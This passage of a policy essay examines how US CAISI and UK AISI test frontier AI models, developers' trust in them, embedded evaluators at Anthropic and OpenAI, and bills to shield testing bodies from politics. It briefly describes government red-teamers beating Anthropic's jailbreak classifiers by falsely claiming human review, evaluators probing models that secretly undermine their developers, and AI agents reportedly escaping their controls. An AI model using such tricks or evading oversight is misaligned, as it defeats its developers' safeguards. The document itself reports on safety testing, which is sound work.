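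By the end of testing, UK AISI thought the safeguards were substantially stronger. Its testers could still find universal jailbreaks, but these took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings. OpenAI had turned off account bans for the testers, and an ordinary attacker would probably have been banned before finishing.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes similar access. The company gave both institutes several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, a system that detects and blocks jailbreaks. Government testers got past an early version by falsely claiming that a human had reviewed the material. Another attack disguised harmful exchanges so effectively that Anthropic redesigned the safeguards instead of just fixing that vulnerability.

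Anthropic also shared a list of known weaknesses and let testers see the score its classifiers gave each attempt. During critical periods the teams were in touch every day. Anthropic mostly credits the "government red-teamers" together, so its account doesn't show how much CAISI and UK AISI each found.

The access both companies gave testers is better evidence of trust than their praise, since both had reasons to report success. A company that expected the government to leak its secrets would be unlikely to give testers a list of its known weaknesses. Much of this work took place after the dismissals at NIST and the renaming to CAISI, so neither change had driven the companies away.

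NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) presented the collaboration as a task that Trump had given CAISI in the AI Action Plan. The plan was only two months old, but the document also said CAISI had been helping American developers for a year, so officials had given a continuing partnership a new political justification.

### Three more agreements and a missing web page

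On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST also disclosed that CAISI had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect Howard Lutnick's instructions and the Action Plan, but didn't say which terms had changed.

The 2024 agreements were about studying safety risks and ways to reduce them. The 2026 announcement added understanding "the state of international AI competition" to the aims. Changes like this make a voluntary agreement weak protection, but the earlier partners had to agree to the new terms and could have left instead.

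The agreements allow testing in classified environments, and developers often give CAISI versions of their models with weakened safeguards or none. Experts from other agencies can join the tests and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group that CAISI convenes on AI and national security. Their expertise should improve the tests, but their involvement also means that more people in government see the results.

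Six days after the announcement, the Commerce Department's page about the three agreements was gone. Rozen (2026) reported in *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* that the link led to an error message on the afternoon of May 11 and later redirected readers to CAISI's website. The department and the White House did not immediately reply to questions. According to Transformer, the department removed the material without explanation.

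Deleting the announcement did not cancel the three agreements, and there is no evidence that any of them ended. The developers lost little because they had never needed the publicity. The removal matters more to outsiders, who have few other ways to learn which companies have agreed to government tests. It also made the administration look unsure whether it wanted people to know about the agreements.

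### Burns, Mythos and the case that trust fell

The White House reportedly removed Collin Burns as CAISI's director in April because of his time at Anthropic. This meant that officials hostile to Anthropic had a say in who would see its unreleased models. Other developers could conclude that testers' jobs depended on the administration's view of their former employers.

Anthropic's competitors might have had their own reasons to object to Burns, who would have had access to their secrets, but there is no evidence that any of them complained.

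The June restrictions on Mythos and Fable seem worse for trust because they apparently came only days after CAISI's tests. Other developers could easily suspect that cooperating with the testers had helped the government build a case against Anthropic.

The reported events don't support that suspicion, since Amazon's jailbreak, not CAISI's results, set off the affair. Anthropic would probably have faced the controls even if it had never let CAISI test its models. It later had to satisfy CAISI's testers to get the controls lifted, so refusing to work with them could have made things worse. A company in that position has more reason to cooperate with the testers, even though it has less reason to trust the government.

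OpenAI also complained politely about the process in July, shortly after the administration had held up GPT-5.6. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wrote that the government was testing models before it had finished designing the rules for doing so. Lehane called for "a consistent and repeatable approach" and warned against an undefined federal process. Such a process can leave a developer unsure when it will be allowed to sell its product, even if it trusts its testers completely.

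### More partners and a request for money

The May agreements raised the number of developers with publicly announced agreements from two to at least five. One new partner was Elon Musk's xAI, which hadn't been an early member of US AISI's consortium. CAISI had therefore gained access to more companies than the Biden administration's institute had announced.

OpenAI also wanted CAISI to grow. In a letter to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, Lehane (2025) asked the government to give it all the staff and technical capabilities it needs and to make it the "front door" for AI companies dealing with Washington. He also suggested a yearly report on its tests and a greater role for its experts in national security assessments.

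In June 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar request to Congress. According to Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman to urge US lawmakers not to require AI model approvals* (2026), the company wanted more money for testing at the Commerce Department and more scientists with expertise in cybersecurity, biological weapons and national security. In July Lehane again argued for strengthening CAISI, five weeks after officials had reportedly told it to pause its public reports.

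These requests suggest that OpenAI found the testers competent. A company that wanted government testing only for show would have little reason to ask for more specialists, who would find more faults in its products. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* again credited CAISI and UK AISI with concrete improvements to the company's systems.

The evidence about Anthropic is more limited. CAISI's July report on GLM-5.2 included results for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 with some safeguards switched off. Switching off safeguards normally requires the developer's help, so Anthropic had given CAISI deep access at some point, though CAISI may have run those tests before the June dispute.

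### Cooperation for other reasons

Companies may also cooperate to head off stricter rules or to please the administration. By the time the three developers signed in May, officials had become much more interested in oversight. Axios called the agreements a sharp change from the White House's earlier preference for rapid innovation without guardrails. Signing a voluntary agreement was an easy way to show goodwill, and a company could still leave later.

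OpenAI's Sam Altman asked Congress for more testing but opposed any requirement that the government approve models before release. The Next Web's *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* describes this as a pitch for "capacity to evaluate models rather than authority to block them". Reuters noted that federal requirements could hurt the industry's profits by delaying new models, and that OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public.

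The 2025 letter went further and proposed that Congress exempt companies that worked with CAISI from state laws on frontier model safety. The exemption would be valuable to a developer operating in several states, even one that thought CAISI's tests were useless.

OpenAI does support some binding rules, but it objects mainly to letting the government approve each model before release. In July, Lehane supported requirements for independent audits, incident reports, strong security and whistleblower protection. OpenAI has also described working with Congress on mandatory national safety requirements, and has argued that governments should set common standards for when AI development should slow or stop.

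The risk a company takes helps distinguish trust from self-interest. A company risks little by signing an agreement and nothing by asking taxpayers to fund a testing center, but it takes a real risk when it shares internal designs and known weaknesses. OpenAI and Anthropic shared both in 2025, when the administration was still hostile to regulating AI, so they probably did trust the testers.

Neither company has published an equally detailed account of its work with the US center since the events of spring and summer 2026. Developers probably still respect the testers' skills but have less confidence in the officials above them, and they cooperate partly because refusing now looks dangerous. The effect on trust varies by company. Anthropic has the strongest reason for distrust, while xAI and Google may have seen nothing to worry them.

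### The public and allied governments

The public's interests can conflict with the developers'. In the 2025 letter, Lehane asked the government to exempt sensitive technical data that companies shared with CAISI from the Freedom of Information Act, which lets people request federal records. An exemption could make companies more willing to report a dangerous flaw, but it would also make it harder for a journalist to find out whether the government had known about the flaw and done nothing.

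The Associated Press story carried by ABC News contrasts AI testing with car safety. Federal researchers crash cars into walls, analyse the damage and share the data with the public, so a buyer doesn't need to trust the manufacturer or take the government's conclusion entirely on faith. The US center's reporting to the White House and its silence on American models therefore damage public trust more than developers' trust, since a company might welcome officials who soften an embarrassing finding.

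Allied governments need the United States both to share results honestly and to let them test American models. CAISI and UK AISI were still able to work together on Kimi K3 in July 2026. But in September the White House asked American developers to withhold new models from UK AISI, and the request stood for 17 days. The companies had no known quarrel with the British testers. UK AISI can therefore lose access because of a decision in Washington, even when a developer trusts it completely.

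### Independent evaluators move in

In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began letting private evaluators work inside their offices. Such evaluators had already gained deeper access in February and March, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, examine their most capable internal systems, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

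Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. The company said it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help criminals or competitors, but outside experts could see that material and tell the public what they concluded. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the company had given six people equipment and workspace.

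METR's first big report under the new arrangement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), showed that METR could see much more than it could publish. The evaluators could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it could help other companies develop AI faster. METR had the right to tell readers about the redactions.

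METR saw less under its earlier terms. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from a document Anthropic had written. Anthropic had the power to veto the review, but it redacted nothing. Deeper access gave METR much more to base its judgement on, but also meant that readers had to take more of that judgement on trust.

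In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI named four evaluators on November 16: METR; Apollo Research, which tests whether AI systems secretly work against their developers; Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory; and Goodfire, which studies what happens inside neural networks. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six spending four months at OpenAI. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a shorter pilot of six weeks, starting in early December. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects terms for all four evaluators' arrangements.

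| Evaluator and company | Subject | An important limit |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | How much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research | Anthropic can redact non-public information |
| METR at OpenAI | Bad behaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model through rewards | The first phase covers only that run |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control | To publish what employees say, Apollo needs OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof |
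| Transluce at OpenAI | How well OpenAI's tests detect deception and similar behaviour | Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and correcting models during training | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |

Critics said these terms fell well short of the "employee-like access" Altman had promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the evaluators seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Von Arx argued that employees help outsiders notice things they would otherwise miss. Apollo can talk freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance.

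OpenAI replied that the industry had no standards for this kind of evaluation and that it expected the relationships to deepen. Evaluators could also ask to speak to more employees. Transluce wrote that its access was not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, welcomed OpenAI's choice of evaluators and its decision to invite them at all, but agreed that the company hadn't kept Altman's promise.

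Evaluators' independence is another concern. Anthropic's criteria say evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they examine. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and must approve the staff. Mowshowitz thought Goodfire's arrangement looked much like contract work. He also cited a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down.

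### Work that still needs a government

The private evaluators mostly add to government testing. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues, much as the British MPs did, that tests of a finished model come too late for some of the worst risks. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model. An evaluator inside the company can check these procedures, which a government tester with access only to the finished model can't do.

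Government testers can check a model's answers against classified material, which a nonprofit can do only if a government shares it. CAISI's 2026 agreements provide for these checks. OpenAI's evaluators are starting with alignment and safeguards during training and internal use, which overlaps very little with checks against classified material.

Developers had other possible reasons for granting the new access, so it also doesn't show that they were replacing the government with friendlier examiners. Anthropic linked its decision partly to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators, and OpenAI said its programme met its commitments under the same accord. Both companies had also come under public pressure after AI agents escaped their controls that summer. The danger is that officials might treat these programmes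 as a reason to neglect their own testers. Transluce warned that embedded assessments "cannot supplant" other forms of public accountability and oversight.

Private evaluators also depend on promises that a company can narrow or withdraw. OpenAI decides whether Transluce gets any access beyond the original terms. Transluce plans to publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions, so the public can at least see if the access was inadequate. NIST's 2024 and 2026 announcements of the US center's agreements contain no similar promise to report what developers refuse.

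## Ways to protect a testing body from changes of government

Officials made the main changes to both testing bodies without a vote in Congress or Parliament. Most proposals for protecting the bodies would prevent a single official from making some of these decisions, but none would protect budget, mandate, leadership and publication all at once.

### Writing the US center into law

The AI Security and Innovation Act, a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, would give the US center a legal basis and a fourth name, the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) would require the Commerce Secretary to run a testing center inside NIST. Its director would evaluate American models and those of foreign adversaries, arrange voluntary testing agreements and help NIST develop voluntary standards. The committee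 also added work on interpretability, on standards for AI agents and on AI systems that do AI research.

The bill would mainly protect the center's mandate, because a president would need Congress to change the law before closing the center or dropping these tasks. It would also give the center a say in AI policy that it lacked during the Mythos affair. The White House would have to include the director in any interagency process on AI policy. The director could also send assessments directly to the National Security Council, so testers could reach the president's advisers without moving to the White House.

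Developers would also gain some protection against future officials using their disclosures against them. The center could publish information from a company only with the company's consent, and no government could use that information to regulate the company's related activities. But the same rule might stop officials from acting on a serious danger that a company had revealed.

The center's leadership and staff would still be exposed to changes of government. The director would have no fixed term or protection against dismissal. The Secretary could use a special hiring power for no more than 15 experts, with pay up to the vice president's salary. Because the text doesn't mention the existing center or its employees, a hostile Secretary could start again with new people, though Commerce would probably rename the present office.

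The law would expire after five years. If Congress passed it in early 2027, a president who took office in January 2029 could not abolish the center without Congress, but could wait three years for its legal basis to expire.

### Why an authorization provides no money

In US law, an authorization permits spending up to a certain sum, and a separate appropriation provides the money. The AI Security and Innovation Act would authorize $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032, but Congress could pass it and then appropriate nothing. Congress can also fund a body it hasn't authorized. It appropriated up to $10 million for CAISI in 2026 although, as FedScoop noted, it had never formally authorized the center.

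Even the authorized sum is less than the $27 million the White House requested for 2027, and less than a quarter of what IFP estimates the center needs. According to Transformer, a House procedural rule stopped the bill's supporters from going above a $20 million ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that Obernolte called the figure "insufficient" and proposed an amendment for $100 million but withdrew it. He admitted that nobody yet knew exactly how much the center needed.

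The closure of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) shows that a statute gives an agency little protection if Congress stops funding it. Congress created OTA by law in 1972 to advise members on science and technology. Six senators and six representatives, divided equally between the parties, oversaw its work, and its director had a six-year term. OTA produced about 750 reports. Republicans won both chambers in the 1994 elections and cut off its funding to save money. When it closed in September 1995, it had about 140 permanent staff and an annual budget of about $22 million.

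Congress never repealed the law that created OTA, so the office still legally exists but has no employees. Its supporters need only an appropriation to reopen it, but they have failed to get one for three decades, and the original staff left long ago. OTA worked for Congress, so presidents had little power over it. The US center is part of the executive branch, so a Secretary can redirect its work even if Congress keeps funding it.

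Multi-year funding would protect the budget more directly. Congress can make money available for several years or with no time limit, and CAISI already has a small example in the $10 million it has from the Technology Modernization Fund, spread over two years. A team that already has its money can start biology tests that will take a year to build. But a later Congress can cancel any money the center has not yet committed, and an administration can withhold funds, as the Trump administration did in 2025 with foreign aid that Congress had approved. The British Spending Review's three-year budgets give UK AISI some of the same stability, but the Treasury can reopen them.

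### The Great American AI Act

Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a much larger role for the center in a draft bill announced on June 4 (Office of Rep. Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). The draft would authorize $100 million a year for 2027 to 2029 (Office of Rep. Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*). The center could also charge fees to auditors and large frontier developers. If Congress let it spend those fees directly, it would depend less on annual appropriations.

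The center would license private auditors, called independent verification organizations. Every developer with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, then hire a licensed auditor to check whether the developer followed the plan and whether the plan was good enough. Auditors would send their reports to the center and could refer violations to the federal attorney general. State attorneys general could also choose to receive the reports.

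This arrangement would protect evaluation work better than the center itself. If a new president neglected the government's testers, companies would still need auditors, and state officials of either party could still read the findings. The sponsors also argue that private organizations can adapt faster than a federal regulator (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026).

But the Commerce Secretary would appoint the director who grants and revokes the licenses, so a political appointee could pressure every auditor at once. Developers would choose and presumably pay their auditors, which gives auditors a reason to be lenient. Transformer also points out that developers would not have to follow the auditors' recommendations.

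Neither proposal appears to have become law by early December 2026. The House Science Committee approved the AI Security and Innovation Act 29–0 on June 25, which is the last reported step. The Great American AI Act was still a draft in July, when Transformer reported that it had almost no chance of passing in the current Congress because most Democrats thought it would override too many state AI laws. A Senate bill that would establish the center in law, the Future of AI Innovation Act, dates from February. MeriTalk reported that an earlier version had cleared a committee in 2024.

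Any of these bills that Congress doesn't pass by January 3, 2027 will expire. Democrats will then control both chambers (Smith, 2026, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*). Brian Babin, the Republican who promised to "get that number right" on the center's funding, will no longer chair the House Science Committee. The unanimous vote in June suggests a new version could still win support from both parties. Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were also working on a bipartisan AI safety bill in September (LaCasse, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*).

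### Where to put the center

The AI Security and Innovation Act would allow, but not require, the Secretary to study moving the center out of NIST, but only to another position within the Commerce Department. Some members of Congress have considered moving it outside Commerce, including to the departments of Energy, War and State, according to Transformer. One reason is that Commerce exists to promote economic growth, which can conflict with reporting that a profitable product is dangerous.

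| Location | Independence | Influence | Classified information |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | Fairly strong: a scientific agency with its own review of publications | Weak: several levels below the officials who decide | Depends on other agencies |
| Separate Commerce office | Weaker: closer to a political appointee | Better: Commerce controls technology exports | Depends on other agencies |
| Energy Department | Mixed: contractors employ most national laboratory scientists, but the department also works with AI companies on supercomputing | Strong on nuclear risks, less so on other AI decisions | Strong, especially on nuclear weapons |
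| NSA or another security agency | Weak for publication, because secrecy is normal | Strong on hacking | Strongest |
| White House | Weakest: staff work directly for the president's aides | Strongest | Good for staff with clearances |

Most scientists at the Energy Department's national laboratories are not federal employees, so a government-wide dismissal of probationary workers would not directly affect them. The department could still cancel their projects.

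Placing the testing body inside a security agency would give testers the best secret evidence, but businesses and foreign governments would probably get fewer published results. A company might also hesitate to give an intelligence agency a model with its safeguards removed, because the agency could use it for purposes other than testing.

A testing center based in the White House would face disruption at every change of administration, because a new president normally replaces senior White House staff. Being based there would give the center influence, and CAISI's leaders may already be reporting there informally, but that influence would depend on one president's interest.

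The center probably does best inside Commerce, with legal rights to consult the security agencies and attend White House meetings. Testers with clearances can work with classified material at another agency, as CAISI's 2026 agreements already allow. Giving a White House office the independence of a scientific agency would be much harder. A Commerce office separate from NIST makes sense if the center starts licensing auditors, because NIST has little experience as a regulator.

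### Fixed terms and the power to remove a director

Neither American proposal would give the director a fixed term, and a fixed term gives little protection unless the law also limits the reasons for dismissal. The commissioner of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which measures employment and prices, has a four-year term, but Trump dismissed Commissioner Erika McEntarfer in August 2025, about a year and a half into hers, on the day the bureau published a weak jobs report.

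On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court made it much harder to write stronger protection into law. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, it ruled 6–3 that Congress could not restrict the president's power to remove members of the Federal Trade Commission. According to the Court, Trump had dismissed commissioner Rebecca Slaughter without citing any of the causes the law required, telling her that her service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that members of dozens of similar agencies have probably lost their protection too. The same day, the Court upheld the protection of the Federal Reserve's governors, citing the bank's distinct history.

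The center's director is in a different legal position. The Constitution distinguishes principal officers, who typically lead departments and agencies, from "inferior officers", who work under them and whom a department head may appoint. The Court had previously let Congress protect from removal some inferior officers with limited duties and no policymaking role. *Slaughter* didn't settle whether Congress can still do this. Lawfare argued that the decision is best read as covering only principal officers, but noted that the majority never clearly said so.

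A director who only runs voluntary tests would have a reasonable case for protection from removal. The Court's examples of executive power in *Slaughter* were issuing rules that bind companies, deciding cases against them and suing them. The AI Security and Innovation Act would give the director no regulatory or enforcement power. A director who licensed auditors under the Great American AI Act would have a weaker case. Congress may therefore have to choose between giving the center more authority and giving its director more job security.

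Congress could require Senate approval of the director instead. That would discourage a president from picking someone unqualified, but the post might stay empty for months while the Senate deliberated. Limits on dismissal would not help a candidate whom the White House rejected before appointment. A protected term would also make it harder to remove a director who was incompetent or partisan.

### A duty to publish

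The AI Security and Innovation Act would allow the director to publish evaluations but not require it. The original bill, the House Science Committee's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), required the director to publish standards and guidelines, but the committee removed that requirement. Congress began asking in August why the center had stopped releasing some reports, according to the Associated Press story carried by ABC News. Under the bill, the decision to publish evaluations would still belong to the director, and the Secretary could dismiss the director.

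A legal duty to publish would have made the June 2026 pause much harder to impose, because officials cannot lawfully order an agency to ignore a statute. The law would need exceptions for working attacks, weapons information and trade secrets, and officials could interpret them too broadly. Congress could make such abuse easier to spot by requiring the center to publish a list of completed evaluations, with a reason for each one it withheld. An administration could still order fewer tests. Developers might also refuse voluntary testing if every bad result would become public, so a strong duty to publish may require compulsory access to models.

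The Great American AI Act would instead require developers to publish their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, with redactions for trade secrets and national security. White House officials could not stop those reports by instructing the center, but readers would get the company's account of its own product.

### Statutory powers in Britain

The Commons committee that found UK AISI had no legal right of access wanted Parliament to consider the gap alongside nine others. An access law could require developers to submit certain models before release, set a deadline and impose fines for refusal. It would protect testing if a developer changed its mind, but not if a government cut the institute's budget or told it to test something else. If the law only allowed a minister to demand access, a later minister could decline to use the power.

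The institute has so far relied on good relations with companies. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes it as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow. Compulsory tests could make companies less willing to share the internal documents they now provide voluntarily. Parliament could reduce that risk by having a separate regulator decide on penalties.

A British statute is also easier to undo than an American one. A government with a secure majority in the House of Commons can usually repeal a law, while an American president needs the support of both chambers of Congress, including, in most cases, 60 of 100 senators. The main protection in Britain is that repeal requires a public vote in Parliament and takes up some of its time.

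Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility, which makes the official economic forecasts, is a possible model. Under a 2011 act, the finance minister needs the consent of a Commons committee to appoint or dismiss its leaders, and the office must produce at least two forecasts a year. In September 2022, these rules did not stop Kwasi Kwarteng, then finance minister, from announcing large tax cuts without a forecast, and investors sold British government bonds. Parliament changed the law in 2024 so that the office could assess major measures without a request. Similar rules would let UK AISI publish a warning even if the prime minister didn't want one.

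### An industry body modeled on FINRA

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed moving much of the testing work outside the government. His model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that supervises American brokerage firms and gets its money from them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, oversees FINRA.

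In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis called for a standards body with independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI on its board. The body would choose benchmarks and set the scores at which a model counts as "frontier". Developers would at first submit frontier models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, frontier models would have to pass them before being deployed in the United States. Models below the threshold, including most from startups and universities, would be exempt.

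Industry funding would protect the budget from Congress and let the body pay salaries closer to those at AI companies. An independent board would also make it harder for a president to remove a director in four days. But the companies paying for the tests would want easy ones, and during the voluntary stage they could threaten to leave. Hassabis's company would be among those tested. The body would initially consult developers when designing its tests, and only later build tests that developers had not seen.

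Politics could still affect the private body. Hassabis wants it to work with federal agencies and the national laboratories on national security tests, and those agencies could withdraw their help. A federal agency would oversee it, and after *Slaughter* the president can probably replace the leaders of most such agencies at will. A private body that pays well might also hire away the government's remaining testers.

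Anthropic's Dario Amodei prefers a federal agency that could block a release from the start, according to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026). Such an agency would give test results much more force, but a president who controlled it would have more power over individual companies.

Hassabis told Axios that he wanted the body running before the end of 2026 (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). Within days, the White House was reviewing a similar plan (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*). Kahn's *A FINRA for AI?* (2026) described growing support. By autumn the administration was considering letting the industry set up its own standards body under the Super Intelligence Force, but there is no sign that one has started testing models.

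### The case against insulation

Elected governments have a good claim to direct the bodies they pay for. President Biden created US AISI through executive action, and a successor with different priorities had the same right to change its tasks. Voters can remove a president or a prime minister, but they cannot vote out a protected director. The Pacific Legal Foundation's *Supreme Court rules for presidential removal power in Trump v. Slaughter* makes this argument about the officials in that case, who it says could set policy and bring enforcement actions with "no meaningful check on their power".

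Experts can also have strong policy views. If the people who care most about AI risk are the most likely to take government testing jobs, a fully insulated center might favor their priorities over the public's. A detailed mandate can become outdated. If Congress had fixed US AISI's 2024 tasks in law, the center might have had to wait for new legislation before evaluating Chinese models.

These objections are much stronger against protecting officials who can block a product than against protecting people who measure what it does. A president who reads that a model helps hackers can still allow its release. Hiding or altering the test results is harder to defend, because it prevents voters and legislators from judging that decision.

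It also matters whether a government redirects a testing body openly. Howard Lutnick announced CAISI's tasks in 2025, so anyone could criticise them, but the public learned of the 2026 pause in its reports only through unnamed sources. Congress could require the administration to notify it, with reasons, within a few days of dismissing a director, changing the center's tasks or holding back a report. The president could still do all three. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned general procedural rules for how agencies do their work, so a notice requirement may have a better chance in court than a protected term.
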